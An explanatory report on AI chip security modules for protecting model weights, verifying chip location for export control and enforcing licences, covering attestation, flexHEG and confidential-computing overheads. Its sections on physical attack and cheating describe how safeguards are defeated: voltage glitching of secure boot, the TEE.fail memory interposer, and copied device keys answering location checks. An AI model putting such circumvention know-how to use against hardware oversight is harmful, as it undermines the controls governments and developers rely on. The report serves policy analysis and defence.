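# Using one on-chip security module for weight protection, export control and usage limits

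## What an on-chip security module is and which jobs are proposed for it

AI chips are the processors companies use to train and run large AI models. Nvidia's graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best known. AI chips made for data centres contain a security module, a part of the chip or board that holds secret keys, checks firmware (the low-level software that operates the chip) and signs statements about the device. Its main commercial use today is to protect data. A company that runs its model on somebody else's chips can keep the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) encrypted until the module has shown that the chip is genuine and runs approved firmware.

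Researchers and US legislators have proposed further uses for this kind of hardware. If a chip already holds a secret key that protects a model, that key could also sign evidence of the chip's location for a government that controls exports. The module could also stop the chip when its owner has no valid licence. Whether it should depends partly on what such a module can do, which is easiest to see by following one chip from the moment it gets power.

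### From power-on to the first signed statement

Two secret keys matter here. The first, the device key, is unique to one chip and stays inside it. In Nvidia's H100, according to dotmagazine (2026), it is an identity that the manufacturer burns into the silicon. Anyone can use the matching public key to check the chip's signatures, but not to forge them. The second, the firmware signing key, stays with the manufacturer, and the chip carries only the matching public key.

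When the chip powers on, it first runs instructions from read-only memory that nobody can change after manufacture. These instructions fetch the firmware from storage, check its signature against the manufacturer's public key, and start the firmware only if the signature is valid. Otherwise, the chip stops booting. This process is called secure boot, and it requires the manufacturer to sign every firmware release.

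A valid signature is not quite enough, because the manufacturer also signed older firmware containing bugs that later releases fixed. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a solution called rollback protection, in which the chip keeps a version number in secure memory and does not run firmware whose own number is too low.

During start-up the module also computes hashes of the firmware, short fingerprints that change if even one bit of the firmware changes. A model's owner can use these hashes to check the chip remotely, in a procedure called attestation. The owner sends the chip a fresh random number, and the module signs a report containing that number, the chip's identity and the hashes. The owner then verifies the signature (Nvidia runs a remote service that does this for the H100), compares the hashes with those of approved firmware,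 and checks that the report contains the random number, which shows that the report is new. If everything matches, the owner can release the key that decrypts the weights.

The whole chain depends on the read-only memory, the device key and the circuits that use them, which engineers call the root of trust. Every other security check on the device works only if these parts are correct, and no later check verifies them. Someone who copies the device key out of a chip can use a laptop to produce valid statements about that chip, even if the chip is somewhere else or no longer exists.

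An attacker may not need the key. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot is to replace the firmware and then disturb the supply voltage just as the chip checks the signature, so that the check passes when it should fail. Designers can repeat the check several times and look for inconsistencies, but not every device has this protection. Attestation is also limited, since it shows which firmware is running but not whether that firmware has bugs.

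### Showing tampering and reacting to it

In April 2025, Nvidia offered confidential computing (running a workload so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter it, with attestation as proof) only in early access and within a single server. Its Vera Rubin NVL72, announced at the CES trade show in 2026, encrypts every connection across 72 GPUs and 36 central processors, VentureBeat reports. Petrie and Aarne noted in 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its implementation would withstand sophisticated tampering by someone with physical access to the hardware.

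The weaker form of physical protection is a tamper-evident enclosure, which shows afterwards that somebody opened it. bunnie studios' *Evaluating Precursor's Hardware Security* gives the most basic example, a warranty sticker over a screw. More serious versions rely on the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use to monitor nuclear material. The stronger form is a tamper-responsive enclosure, in which sensors detect the intrusion and a circuit wipes the secret keys or disables the chip before the intruder can reach the keys. One common sensor is a fine conductive mesh in the enclosure wall, whose electrical resistance changes when a drill or probe breaks it. In an intermediate design, the device derives its secret key from the physical properties of the enclosure, so opening the enclosure destroys the key without any battery or alarm.

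None of this is new for small security devices. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Tamper Resistance* describes the IBM 4758, a cryptographic processor of the early 2000s with a tamper-sensing mesh. The processor was the first commercial product to pass evaluation at the US government's highest level at the time. Petrie and Aarne count four devices on sale with the top rating under the current standard, from IBM and Private Machines.

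AI chips are harder to enclose, largely because of heat. A single Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so the enclosure has to let air or coolant through while keeping probes out. False alarms are another problem. As bunnie studios warns, a device that wipes its keys by mistake loses whatever those keys protected. If the device destroys itself by mistake, the owner also loses an expensive chip. Petrie and Aarne think nation-state attackers can probably defeat even the best current enclosures, at a cost per device that outsiders can't estimate well.

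In *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) concludes that tamper evidence is the right standard. He models this on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspections aim to catch diversion of nuclear material rather than make it physically impossible. This standard seems right for some of the security module's proposed jobs but wrong for others.

### The four jobs, and the difference between verifying and enforcing

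Proposals for the module come down to four jobs:

- Weight protection keeps a model's weights encrypted everywhere outside hardware that has attested to its identity and firmware.
- Location verification checks roughly where a chip is, for example from how long its signed answers take to reach a server at a known place, and does not affect whether the chip runs.
- An operating licence is a signed, expiring permission without which a chip refuses some or all work.
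- A workload limit is a rule that the device itself enforces about what, or how much, it may compute.

Weight protection is already sold as confidential computing. Location verification needs little more from the hardware. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) point out in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* that the device only has to attest reliably to its own identity, although stronger protection of the device key would make the location check more trustworthy. Licences and workload limits need more from the hardware, because the module must be able to stop the chip.

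A security module could either verify or enforce a cap on the computation used to train a model, which researchers measure in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single arithmetic steps. A module that verifies would count the operations and sign a statement that training took fewer than a set number. If it took more, a person or an institution would have to decide how to respond. A module that enforces would halt the chip at the limit. Both designs could use the same counter circuit, but a fault in it would produce a missing or wrong statement in the verifying design and may stop a data centre from operating in the enforcing one.

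The same division applies to location. A location restriction uses the same measurement as location verification, but also makes the chip stop or slow down unless it can show that it is in an allowed place. Weight protection fits the division less neatly, because the module withholds readable weights but leaves the chip's owner free to use the chip for any other work.

Petrie and colleagues divide the proposed jobs into finer categories. Verification covers any mechanism that lets a chip's user prove a claim about the chip to someone else. A rule guarantees that the chip cannot run certain workloads. A binding commitment is a rule that the owner accepts voluntarily and cannot lift for a set period, which could matter to a company or state that wants others to believe its promise. Discretionary enforcement, which includes operating licences, requires an authority to approve work before the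 chip will do it.

The distinction also determines how much physical protection a job needs. Petrie and Aarne think a tamper-evident enclosure is enough for verification, because nobody could open a large number of devices without leaving traces. A rule about future use needs an enclosure that disables the chip before the module can be removed, because an owner who no longer minds getting caught could otherwise cut the module out and keep using the chip.

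Some verification is also possible without new hardware. Existing processors can run software in a protected area and sign a record of it. The record is hard to fake, but the operator can still run other software without any record. Purely mathematical proofs of what a computer did are possible in theory, but IFP's *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification* describes them as still requiring far too much computation for AI workloads.

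Petrie and colleagues argue that devices set up only for verification would give states no new coercive power. That holds for the device alone, but is less clear for the arrangement around it. Petrie and Aarne sketch firmware that needs occasional authorisation from the manufacturer or a regulator, given only if auditors have received evidence that the owner followed the rules. Such a scheme makes a verified fact the condition for a licence, and it may require changing only the firmware, not the hardware. The update authority, meaning whoever holds the keys that can change the module's firmware or rules, could therefore move from verifying to enforcing.

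### The flexHEG design

The most detailed proposal for a module that could do all four jobs is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. It adds two components to an AI chip. The guarantee processor observes the chip's work and checks or enforces rules about it. The secure enclosure surrounds the chip, its memory and the guarantee processor to protect them from physical interference.

In the strongest version, the guarantee processor sits on the path by which data and instructions enter and leave the chip, a position that Petrie and Aarne call an interlock. There it can monitor all the traffic, encrypt what leaves the enclosure and block the flow if its rules require it. Monitoring one chip reveals very little about a large training run, because each chip on its own appears to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication. The guarantee processors would therefore attach signed receipts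 to intermediate results. If three devices contribute X, Y and Z operations to a result, the next receipt records the sum. A final receipt can state only that the total stayed under a threshold, so an outside party would see that and nothing about the model.

The amount of computing work an interlock requires depends on where it sits. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all traffic between an H100 and its memory would take work equal to about 11% of the chip's computing power. The figure is about 3% for the fast links between neighbouring chips and about 0.5% for the slower connection to the wider network. These are order-of-magnitude estimates for encryption alone. Ansari considers the full performance loss from passing all the chip's traffic through such a processor an open engineering question. Replacing the network card looks attractive partly because the figure for the network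 connection is low, and partly because a third party could do it without redesigning the chip.

The enclosure's tamper sensors and response circuit would be separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger the response remotely.

Proponents of the security module want its design to be open source and auditable, because rival states would have to trust the same device. Today's equivalents are mostly proprietary. Outsiders could compare published designs with scans of randomly chosen chips, or three processors from different manufacturers could run the same checks and vote on the result. These measures may well not satisfy a determined rival. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) cites a survey of methods for verifying chip manufacture, which found that no single technique gives sufficient assurance against a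 highly capable adversary. For example, a manufacturer could hide a flaw in the doping of individual transistors, which no update can repair once the chip is in use. The paper instead proposes monitoring the data centre's outside connections, using a design in which the two sides need not trust any processor in common.

The rules should also be updatable, since both AI and policy change. Depending on the configuration, the chip's owner could change them, or a group of states could do so if all of them sign. Petrie and colleagues suggest that guarantee processors might have to install an update regularly, say every three months, or else block the chip. They propose this as a way to distribute security fixes and rule changes, but it would also work as an operating licence, because a chip whose owner receives no update would stop working.

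### Where the idea came from and what exists in 2026

Two reports from January 2024 set out much of the groundwork: *Secure, Governable Chips* by Aarne, Fist and Withers, from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, and *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* by Kulp and colleagues, from the research organisation RAND. The RAND report looked for technical features that could exempt chips from export controls. *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)*, an August 2024 memo, cites both reports and presented flexHEG as a research programme. The concept came from David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. An interim report followed, and then, in April 2025, a three-part report commissioned by the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government research funder. Its last part, *International Security Applications of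 Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025), covers uses between states.

Dalrymple's original device would have applied its rules entirely by itself and sent nothing to any authority. The memo presented this as a way to do without chip registries, location tracking and human inspections. By 2025, Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, had concluded that key parts of this plan were probably infeasible for early versions, partly because a chip cannot observe malicious intent. They also expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, because nobody could justify fully trusting an untested device, and inspectors need a register of who owns each chip and where it is. The device might now verify the chip's location, which the original design was meant to keep private.

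FlexHEG remains a proposal. The memo's goal was to have compelling prototypes by the end of 2025, but teams seem to have publicly shown mostly parts since then. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that monitors a chip's power use. In an undated entry in the PL Network directory, a team says it has demonstrated prototypes of tamper-proof hardware that can enforce policies locally. At the 2025 BSides Las Vegas security conference, researchers presented a way to use commercially available products to make a GPU destroy itself. TamperSec is developing enclosures for AI hardware. In a recruiting post, jonathan h says these can stop even nanometre-scale modifications, and also advertises for engineers to design and prototype the tamper sensors.

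In April 2026, Ansari still classed on-chip metering of computation as requiring research and development, and cited an earlier assessment that found no functional prototypes. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) adds that older chips would stay in service for years with few or no guarantees. Petrie and Aarne estimate that flexHEG hardware built into new chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace other chips in frontier AI development, counting from when a manufacturer starts work on it. Because they wanted deployment by 2027, much of their report concerns firmware changes and parts that fit existing servers.

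## Protecting model weights in hardware

Weight protection has to prevent anyone from copying the model without the developer's authorisation, including the operator of the machine that runs it. Operators are the hardest to stop because they normally have administrator rights over the machine and can physically open it. AI companies have mostly avoided this problem by keeping their best models in the cloud and letting customers send queries over the internet. But many customers would rather process sensitive data on machines they control. Nvidia publishes a reference architecture for running proprietary models on such machines, and says Google is doing this with its Gemini models.

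How much protection the weights need depends on who might try to steal them. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo et al., RAND, 2024) defines five security levels by the attackers a developer could probably keep out. Level 1 holds against amateurs, level 2 against professionals looking for easy targets, and level 3 against criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 holds against the routine operations of the world's leading hacking organisations, which mostly belong to states, and level 5 against their top-priority operations. The report recommends confidential computing as one of many measures.

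Google DeepMind later used these levels in its own safety framework. In January 2025, the US government's AI Diffusion Framework extended export controls from chips to models. Petrie and colleagues note that it would have required certain foreign data centres running controlled models to adopt extensive security measures from 2026, but the Commerce Department withdrew it in May 2025.

### From encrypted weights to a running model

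A GPU does not work alone. An ordinary central processor (CPU) loads the model and sends the GPU its instructions, so the CPU needs protection too. Nvidia therefore requires an Intel or AMD processor that can run a confidential virtual machine, a simulated computer whose memory the processor encrypts with keys that the host system never has. Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025), in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*, and Nvidia's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) describe most of the procedure by which a model's owner can use this arrangement:

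1. The developer encrypts the weights and sends them to the operator. It does not matter who copies the file at this stage, since nobody can read it without the key.
2. The operator starts a confidential virtual machine and assigns one or more GPUs to it. The GPU's firmware and the driver inside the virtual machine then agree on a session key, using a method that works even if somebody is listening.
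3. The GPU signs a report on its firmware, and the CPU signs a report on the software that the virtual machine loaded at launch.
4. A verifier compares both reports with reference values, the hashes of versions known to be good. It should also check revocation lists, on which manufacturers publish certificates they no longer vouch for, for example because someone has extracted a key.
5. If everything matches, the developer's key server sends the decryption key to that virtual machine. The server can encrypt its reply so that no other machine can use it.
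6. The virtual machine decrypts the weights in its protected memory, encrypts them again with the session key, and passes them to the GPU, which decrypts them internally. If the model needs several GPUs, they encrypt the traffic between them.

In the last step, the GPU cannot read the virtual machine's memory directly, so the two exchange data through a shared area called a bounce buffer. Anyone who controls the host can read this buffer but will find only encrypted data. Each message also carries an authentication tag and depends on a counter that both sides keep. If the host changes a message, the tag no longer matches, and if it resends an old one, the counter no longer matches.

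The key in step 5 goes to the virtual machine, so the weights are only as safe as the Intel or AMD processor it runs on. The developer also keeps some control, because the virtual machine loses its keys when it shuts down. It must then attest again before it can run the model, and the developer can refuse to release the key.

### What the protocol stops and what gets past it

An administrator using the host's operating system can read only encrypted memory, and a device recording the connection between CPU and GPU captures only encrypted traffic. Servers contain a management controller that lets technicians reach the hardware remotely even when the main system is off. According to Nertney and Mandakolathur, the GPU in confidential mode blocks this controller's access to customer data and disables the debugging port. It also turns off the performance counters, from which an observer might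 infer what the chip is computing.

A hacker who has taken over the host is in much the same position as the administrator. Both can still cut the power or the network connection, and Nertney and Mandakolathur say the product does not defend against such denial-of-service attacks.

Other ways of stealing a model don't involve reading the chip's memory. In distillation, for example, a customer sends the model many questions and trains another model on the answers. This copies some of the model's behaviour but not its weights. Encryption inside the machine can't prevent it, because the answers have to leave the machine. Developers can only limit how much each customer asks and watch for suspicious patterns.

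Stolen credentials are a more direct threat. The developer normally has a readable copy of the weights somewhere. Someone who logs in as the right employee may be able to download that copy, or set the key server to accept an unprotected machine. The weights would then be stolen even though the chip worked as designed. Bugs in the approved software are a similar problem. The virtual machine contains a large program for serving the model, and a flaw in that program could leak the weights from inside the protected area.

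### Physical attack

Nertney and Mandakolathur list protection against "basic physical attacks" as a goal and sophisticated physical attacks as out of scope. Their examples of basic attacks are interposers on the link between CPU and GPU and on the connection to the server's main memory. An interposer is a device that an attacker places on a connection to record what passes through it.

The second of these promises doesn't hold for the whole system. In October 2025, researchers published TEE.fail, a physical attack that uses an interposer on the main memory of current servers. SecurityWeek reports that it defeated Intel's and AMD's confidential virtual machines and, through them, Nvidia's GPU attestation. Intel (2025) responded that it still considers such attacks out of scope, and AMD took the same view. Intel and AMD therefore do not promise to stop a type of attack that Nvidia's documentation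 counts as basic, and a developer relying on the complete system gets only their weaker promise.

If an operator can fake an attestation, the key server may send the decryption key to an unprotected machine, and one readable copy of the weights is enough to lose the model for good. Revocation helps only once the manufacturer knows which keys are compromised. In terms of RAND's levels, confidential computing seems most useful against insiders and remote intruders. The machine probably also needs guards, cameras or a secure enclosure around it to protect the weights from a state that has it in its own building.

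Outsiders also have trouble checking how good the protection is. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) found that only one component, the GPU's kernel module (part of the driver software), was open source. It offers reasoned guesses about components that its experiments could not reach. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes "severe security challenges", such as untrusted suppliers, in relying on security features built into AI chips. It calls for openly published, heavily vetted designs for secure boot, confidential computing and tamper-proofing. This standard is demanding because it is meant to let rival states rely on the chips, but a developer worried about level 5 attackers has similar reasons for concern.

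### From one GPU to a whole server

The largest models need several GPUs, so protection that covers only one GPU is of limited use to a leading developer. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that GPU confidential computing did not yet support work spread over several GPUs, but it now does.

For its older Hopper GPUs, including the H100 and H200, Nvidia has released a mode that assigns all eight GPUs in a server to one virtual machine. This mode does not encrypt traffic on NVLink, the fast connection between GPUs, so it protects the weights only if nobody taps the links inside the server.

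The Blackwell generation also encrypts NVLink, but software support came later. In August 2025, the contents list of Nvidia's (2025) release notes included only a single-GPU mode for the B200. By July 2026, Nvidia was advertising support for up to eight GPUs on the B200 and B300.

Two companies that sell confidential computing have tested it across multiple GPUs. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) ran and trained models across eight B200s for Confidential.ai. In *The Serialized Bridge*, written for Phala, Yin and Wang (2026) divided a B300 server between two customers, giving each two GPUs. Each customer's virtual machine saw only its own pair. In a test of one pair, data moved between the GPUs at 510 gigabytes per second. Yin and Wang also started virtual machines with four GPUs but did not run a workload on them.

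Yin and Wang found a gap that arises only when a setup has more than one GPU. A program on the host, outside the protected area, decides which GPUs can exchange data and by what route. The customer can check each GPU's attestation, but not this program or the routes it sets. Encryption should keep misdirected traffic unreadable, so the gap is probably less serious than an unencrypted link would be. But the customer still has to trust the host to route data correctly, which attestation was supposed to make unnecessary.

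Nvidia promises near-native performance for the rack-scale Vera Rubin NVL72 in *Confidential AI Solutions*. Asad and Grunseid did not measure traffic between separate servers, but they expect it to be structurally harder to protect efficiently.

Some developers also run the same model on other companies' chips. According to elsiejang1's personal newsletter, *Confidential Computing for AI Workloads*, Anthropic uses Google's AI chips alongside chips from Amazon and Nvidia, and Google's chips do not yet support confidential computing. If that is still right, a thief could ignore the protected GPUs and try to steal an unprotected copy of the same weights.

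### What it costs in speed

Encryption has almost no effect on the GPU's arithmetic. Yin and Wang measured matrix multiplication on a B300 at 99.8% of its normal speed. They explain this by the way the GPU protects its own memory, which is to block access from outside instead of encrypting the contents. (Asad and Grunseid describe the weights in GPU memory as encrypted, but the lack of any slowdown fits Yin and Wang's account better.)

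The delay comes from communication between the virtual machine and the GPU. In Yin and Wang's tests, the speed at which a single process could send data to the GPU fell from 55 to 11 gigabytes per second. Small transfers that would normally overlap also had to run one at a time.

Asad and Grunseid traced another part of the delay to the encrypted command channel, which adds about 12 microseconds each time the CPU sends work to the GPU. vLLM, a popular program for serving language models, did this about 185 times per step of text generation, which should add roughly 2.2 milliseconds. They measured an added 2.28 milliseconds on a step that took 4.51 milliseconds without protection, so throughput fell by a third. The remedy is to record a sequence of instructions and submit it all at once. In a simplified test, protection made an unrecorded step take 2.4 times as long and a recorded step only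 4% longer.

Results therefore depend heavily on software settings, as figures from four vendors show. The fourth vendor is Tinfoil (2026), which also sells confidential computing.

| Source | Chips | Cost when running a model | Cost when training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | B300 | 1.0–7.5% less throughput | not measured |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | about 1–3% less throughput when tuned, 34–39% in an untuned setup | 10–13% |
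| Yin and Wang | B300 | 1–28% less throughput with default settings | not measured |
| Tinfoil | Blackwell | about 1% to over 100% more time per token | 18–32% |

All four have a commercial interest in reporting a small slowdown, and Nvidia's figure of 98% of normal performance is better than most of its own results. Still, the evidence that tuning removes most of the slowdown in running a model seems good, because the researchers changed one setting at a time and saw the slowdown shrink. Yin and Wang closed 57% of the gap in one test by switching off a scheduling option that relies on overlapping transfers. With the option off on both machines, the protected one was about 1% slower than the unprotected one. Their figures come from single runs, so small differences between them mean little.

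The loss is harder to fix in training, because GPUs that train a model together constantly exchange intermediate results. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole 10–13% loss to encrypting this traffic.

Petrie and Aarne guess that developers would accept a cost increase from flexHEG of 1–2% in typical cases, 5% if regulation requires it, and 20% if senior leaders are committed to the idea. By that standard, protecting a model that serves customers is already affordable, but protecting a training run would need a strong reason.

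Faster chips may lose a larger share of their performance to slow transfers between the CPU and GPU. With the same workload, Yin and Wang lost about 10% of performance on a cheaper Blackwell card and about 26% on the much faster B300, which finishes its computing sooner and then waits for the same slow transfers. A newer standard called TDISP would let the CPU and GPU exchange protected data directly, without bounce buffers. Nertney and Mandakolathur describe Blackwell as able to use TDISP with a compatible processor, firmware and driver, but Yin and Wang did not consider it available in mainstream software in May 2026.

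### Releasing weights only to named devices

In today's protocol, the developer keeps a readable copy of the weights and decides which machines receive the key. FlexHEG could remove that freedom through what Petrie and colleagues call controlled deployment. Under their proposal, the guarantee processor would encrypt a model's weights before they leave the device, and only particular other flexHEG devices could decrypt them.

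The sending device could encrypt the decryption key separately for each named recipient, using the public key of that recipient's hardware. The receiving guarantee processor would decrypt the weights inside its enclosure and run the model only with the required safeguards in place, such as a filter that blocks requests for help with weapons. If the training devices followed the same rule, no readable copy would exist outside the hardware, so stealing an employee's credentials would no longer be enough to get one.

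Part of this is possible without flexHEG. A key server can restrict release to a list of specific chips, and its reference values can include the hash of a virtual machine that contains the filter. This can help protect the developer from thieves, but it can't assure anyone else about what the developer will do, because the developer can change the list or the reference values at any time.

Petrie and colleagues have the second situation in mind. In one of their examples, a state promises to deploy its civilian AI models only in known civilian data centres, not secretly in military systems. In another, the state with the leading model lets a rival run it on the rival's own flexHEG devices. The rival could use the model privately, and the leader could not take it away, but the rival could not copy the weights, modify the model or remove its safeguards.

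The second example would need a different protocol from the one Nvidia's customers use. If a machine has to get a key from the developer's server after each restart, the developer can end access by withholding it. For access to be irrevocable, the rival's devices would have to store the key. The leader would then probably also be unable to fix a safeguard that turned out to be weak, unless the rival agreed to install the update. Attestation would show that the filter was running, but not that it worked, and the rival could still distil the model from its answers.

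It would also give the most capable kind of attacker physical access to the hardware that holds the weights. A state that owns the building can work on the hardware for months without interruption, and Petrie and Aarne doubt that even the best current enclosures would withstand this. Protecting the weights would require a tamper-responsive enclosure, because with tamper evidence, the standard Ansari prefers, inspectors would discover the broken enclosure only after the rival had the weights.

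## Checking where a chip is

A developer who releases weights only to named chips knows which chips can run the model, but not which country they are in, and US export controls depend on the country. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, Erich Grunewald of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, describes how smuggling usually works. A shell company or distributor legally imports GPUs into Malaysia or another third country, somebody relabels them and ships them to China, and the shell company disappears. Shipments can range from a handful of GPUs to 10,000.

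The usual ways to locate a device don't work well for chips in data centres. GPS signals are too weak to get through the walls and are easy to fake. Internet addresses are easy to look up but also easy to disguise. In October 2026, the security firm Lava found 32 Nvidia B300 GPUs, at addresses that appeared to be in China, through monitoring software that their operators had left open to the internet. According to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs*, Lava warned that the addresses didn't prove the GPUs were in China, because a proxy there could route traffic for hardware located elsewhere. A smuggler could likewise use a proxy outside China to hide chips that are in China.

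### How a reply time limits the distance

Delay-based location verification, also called ping-based verification, relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light, a limit that is much harder to get around. A computer at a known place, called a landmark server, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts timing. The chip signs the number with its device key and sends it back. The server stops timing when the reply arrives. It can check the signature afterwards, so the check doesn't add to the measured time.

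If the round trip took time *t* and signals travel at speed *v*, then:

distance ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

The formula divides by two because the signal travels out and back. It gives a maximum distance because some of the measured time may not have been spent travelling in a straight line.

In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. Suppose a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply 5 ms after sending a request. A signal can travel 1,000 km in that time, so the chip is at most 500 km away. This rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km from Singapore and would need a round trip of at least 26 ms.

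This calculation assumes that the signal goes through ordinary fibre. Glass slows light by about a third, and a determined smuggler might send part of the signal by radio, which travels at nearly the speed of light in a vacuum, about 300 km per millisecond. A cautious verifier would use that speed instead:

| Assumed signal speed | Maximum distance for a 5 ms reply | Fastest possible reply from 2,600 km away |
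|---|---|---|
| 200 km per ms (fibre) | 500 km | 26 ms |
| 300 km per ms (vacuum) | 750 km | about 17 ms |

A 5 ms reply rules out Shenzhen at the speed of light in either fibre or a vacuum. A 20 ms reply would rule it out only if we assume the fibre speed, which puts the chip at most 2,000 km away. The vacuum speed allows up to 3,000 km.

Signing takes time too. The server measures only the total time, so each millisecond of signing adds 100 km to the fibre limit. If signing took 20 ms, the result would show only that the chip was within 2,000 km, even if it was in the same building as the server. The verifier can safely subtract only the shortest time in which any genuine chip could sign. If it subtracted the usual signing time, an owner who made the chip sign faster could keep it farther away than the result suggests.

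Cables also make detours, and network equipment adds delays. Suppose the chip is in Kuala Lumpur, about 310 km from Singapore, but the cable between them is 450 km long and the equipment adds 1 ms. The reply then takes 5.5 ms even if signing is instant, so the limit on the chip's distance from Singapore is 550 km, which still rules out China.

Land borders are harder to check. Hanoi is only about 140 km from China, so a landmark server there would need a reply within 1.4 ms to show that a chip had not crossed the border, even under the fibre assumption. Signing alone could take longer. More servers can help, because each reply time limits the chip to a circle around that server, and the chip must be inside all the circles. It therefore makes sense to place servers close to the data centres that import many chips, and more densely near the borders of restricted countries.

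### How an owner could try to cheat

The owner of a smuggled chip controls the computer and network around it and can delay its replies for as long as they like, but a delay only enlarges the circle of places the chip could be. No change to the network can get a signal to Shenzhen and back in less than 17 ms, so the owner can't make the chip look closer to a server than it is. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* adds that an unusually large circle would itself be suspicious.

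The verifier loses this protection if it treats the delay as an estimate of the distance instead of an upper limit. Some methods calculate a computer's position from its delays to several servers, and an owner could shift that position by delaying the replies to only some of them. IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* has a section on delay attacks and also uses Japan and China as a case study. Those two countries are fairly easy to tell apart because there is a wide stretch of sea between them. Fukuoka is about 880 km from Shanghai, so a server in Fukuoka could rule out Shanghai if it received a reply in less than about 9 ms, assuming signals travel at their speed in fibre, or 6 ms, assuming the speed of light in a vacuum.

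The owner also can't make the chip in Shenzhen seem closer by having an ordinary computer near the Singapore server answer for it, because that computer doesn't have the device key. It would have to send the random number to Shenzhen and wait for the signature, which takes at least as long as a direct reply. The chip can't sign in advance, because nobody knows the number until the server sends it.

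The check locates the device key, so it locates the chip only if the key has never left it. If the owner copies the key out of the chip, a laptop in Singapore can sign the random number and answer in 5 ms while the chip works in Shenzhen. The server can't detect this as long as the real chip doesn't respond. If the security module were a separate part on the board, an owner might get the same result without copying the key, by leaving the module in Singapore and running the GPU without it.

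A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, unless someone has compromised the hardware. A slow or missing reply is much weaker evidence of smuggling. The network may be busy, or the chip may be broken, in storage or kept offline for security, so someone has to investigate the cause.

Even a correct location doesn't show who is using the chip. A company in China can rent a GPU in Malaysia over the internet, and it will pass every location check because it never moved. Separate US Commerce Department rules for this kind of remote access took effect in November 2026.

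### What the module already provides and what is new

Weight protection already supplies the device key and attestation. Attestation matters here because altered firmware might misuse the key. In Transformer's article, James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute cites Nvidia's documentation as evidence that the processors already contain the key needed for location tracking.

Location verification depends less on the CPU's security than weight protection does, because the CPU only passes messages along and handles no secrets. A compromised CPU can delay or drop messages but can't sign them, and the check tolerates delay. An attack that breaks only the CPU's protection, such as reading the server's main memory, should not make a distant GPU look nearby.

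Location checks need three new things. The first is a set of landmark servers with known positions and reliable clocks, run by someone trustworthy, because a server that is secretly in the wrong place makes every result wrong. The second is a register of each chip's key, owner and expected location. Without it, the check could show that some genuine GPU was near Singapore, but not that another one was missing. The third is a network path from the landmark servers to the chip. Data centres often keep their GPUs behind firewalls, so the operator has to install software or open a connection.

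Checking chip locations looks inexpensive. Transformer reports IAPS estimates of less than $1 million for the firmware update and $2.5–12.5 million a year for 100 to 500 landmark servers, at about $25,000 each. For comparison, the Financial Times found that $1 billion worth of Nvidia chips had reached China in three months. The servers may cost even less than estimated, because a successful demonstration on H100 chips used Google's existing cloud servers as landmarks. The estimates are less informative about the cost of keeping the register accurate as chips are sold, moved and repaired, or of investigating chips that don't respond.

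In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements of a proposed US location-verification law new, untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a congressman who sponsors the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could of course do it, but never put this in writing. Infobae, an Argentine news site, reports his account, citing MIT Technology Review, and notes that Nvidia has not confirmed it. The H100 demonstration suggests that the basic measurement is feasible, but it is less clear how well a system would work across hundreds of data centres, some of whose operators would want it to fail.

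In a report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen, and in an accompanying cost-benefit analysis, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) compared ways to check where chips are. Infobae dates the findings to September 2026. CSET considers ping-based checks and physical inspections the two best methods, and finds ping-based checks more cost-effective. It concludes that the most effective approach would probably be a ping-based system with a small number of inspections.

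It makes sense to combine automated checks with inspections because the two methods fail in different ways. An automated check costs almost nothing to repeat, so it can cover every connected chip every day, whereas an inspector has to travel to each site. But an inspector can discover that a laptop is responding in place of a missing GPU, or that a chip that doesn't respond is broken and on a shelf. Inspectors could choose some sites at random and others based on their ping results. The random visits are important because a smuggler with a copied key would produce normal ping results.

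### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

The closest thing to a working system is Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a service for monitoring GPUs. In December 2025, before the service was released, an Nvidia official described a feature that would use the confidential-computing functions of Nvidia's newest GPUs and estimate a chip's location from delays in its communication with Nvidia's servers. TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling* reports that Nvidia had demonstrated the feature privately and planned to offer it as an optional software update, first for Blackwell chips.

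In its announcement that month, Nvidia presented the software mainly as a way to keep data centres running efficiently. Customers would install it voluntarily, and it could read data from the GPUs but would not be able to change how they work. Nvidia also said its GPUs have no tracking hardware, kill switches or backdoors.

According to Nvidia's documents, the released service runs a program called an agent on each server to collect data about power use, temperature, workload, errors and software settings. The agent also has the GPU attest to Nvidia's verification service, once a day or whenever the customer asks. The documents don't describe a server timing the GPU's reply.

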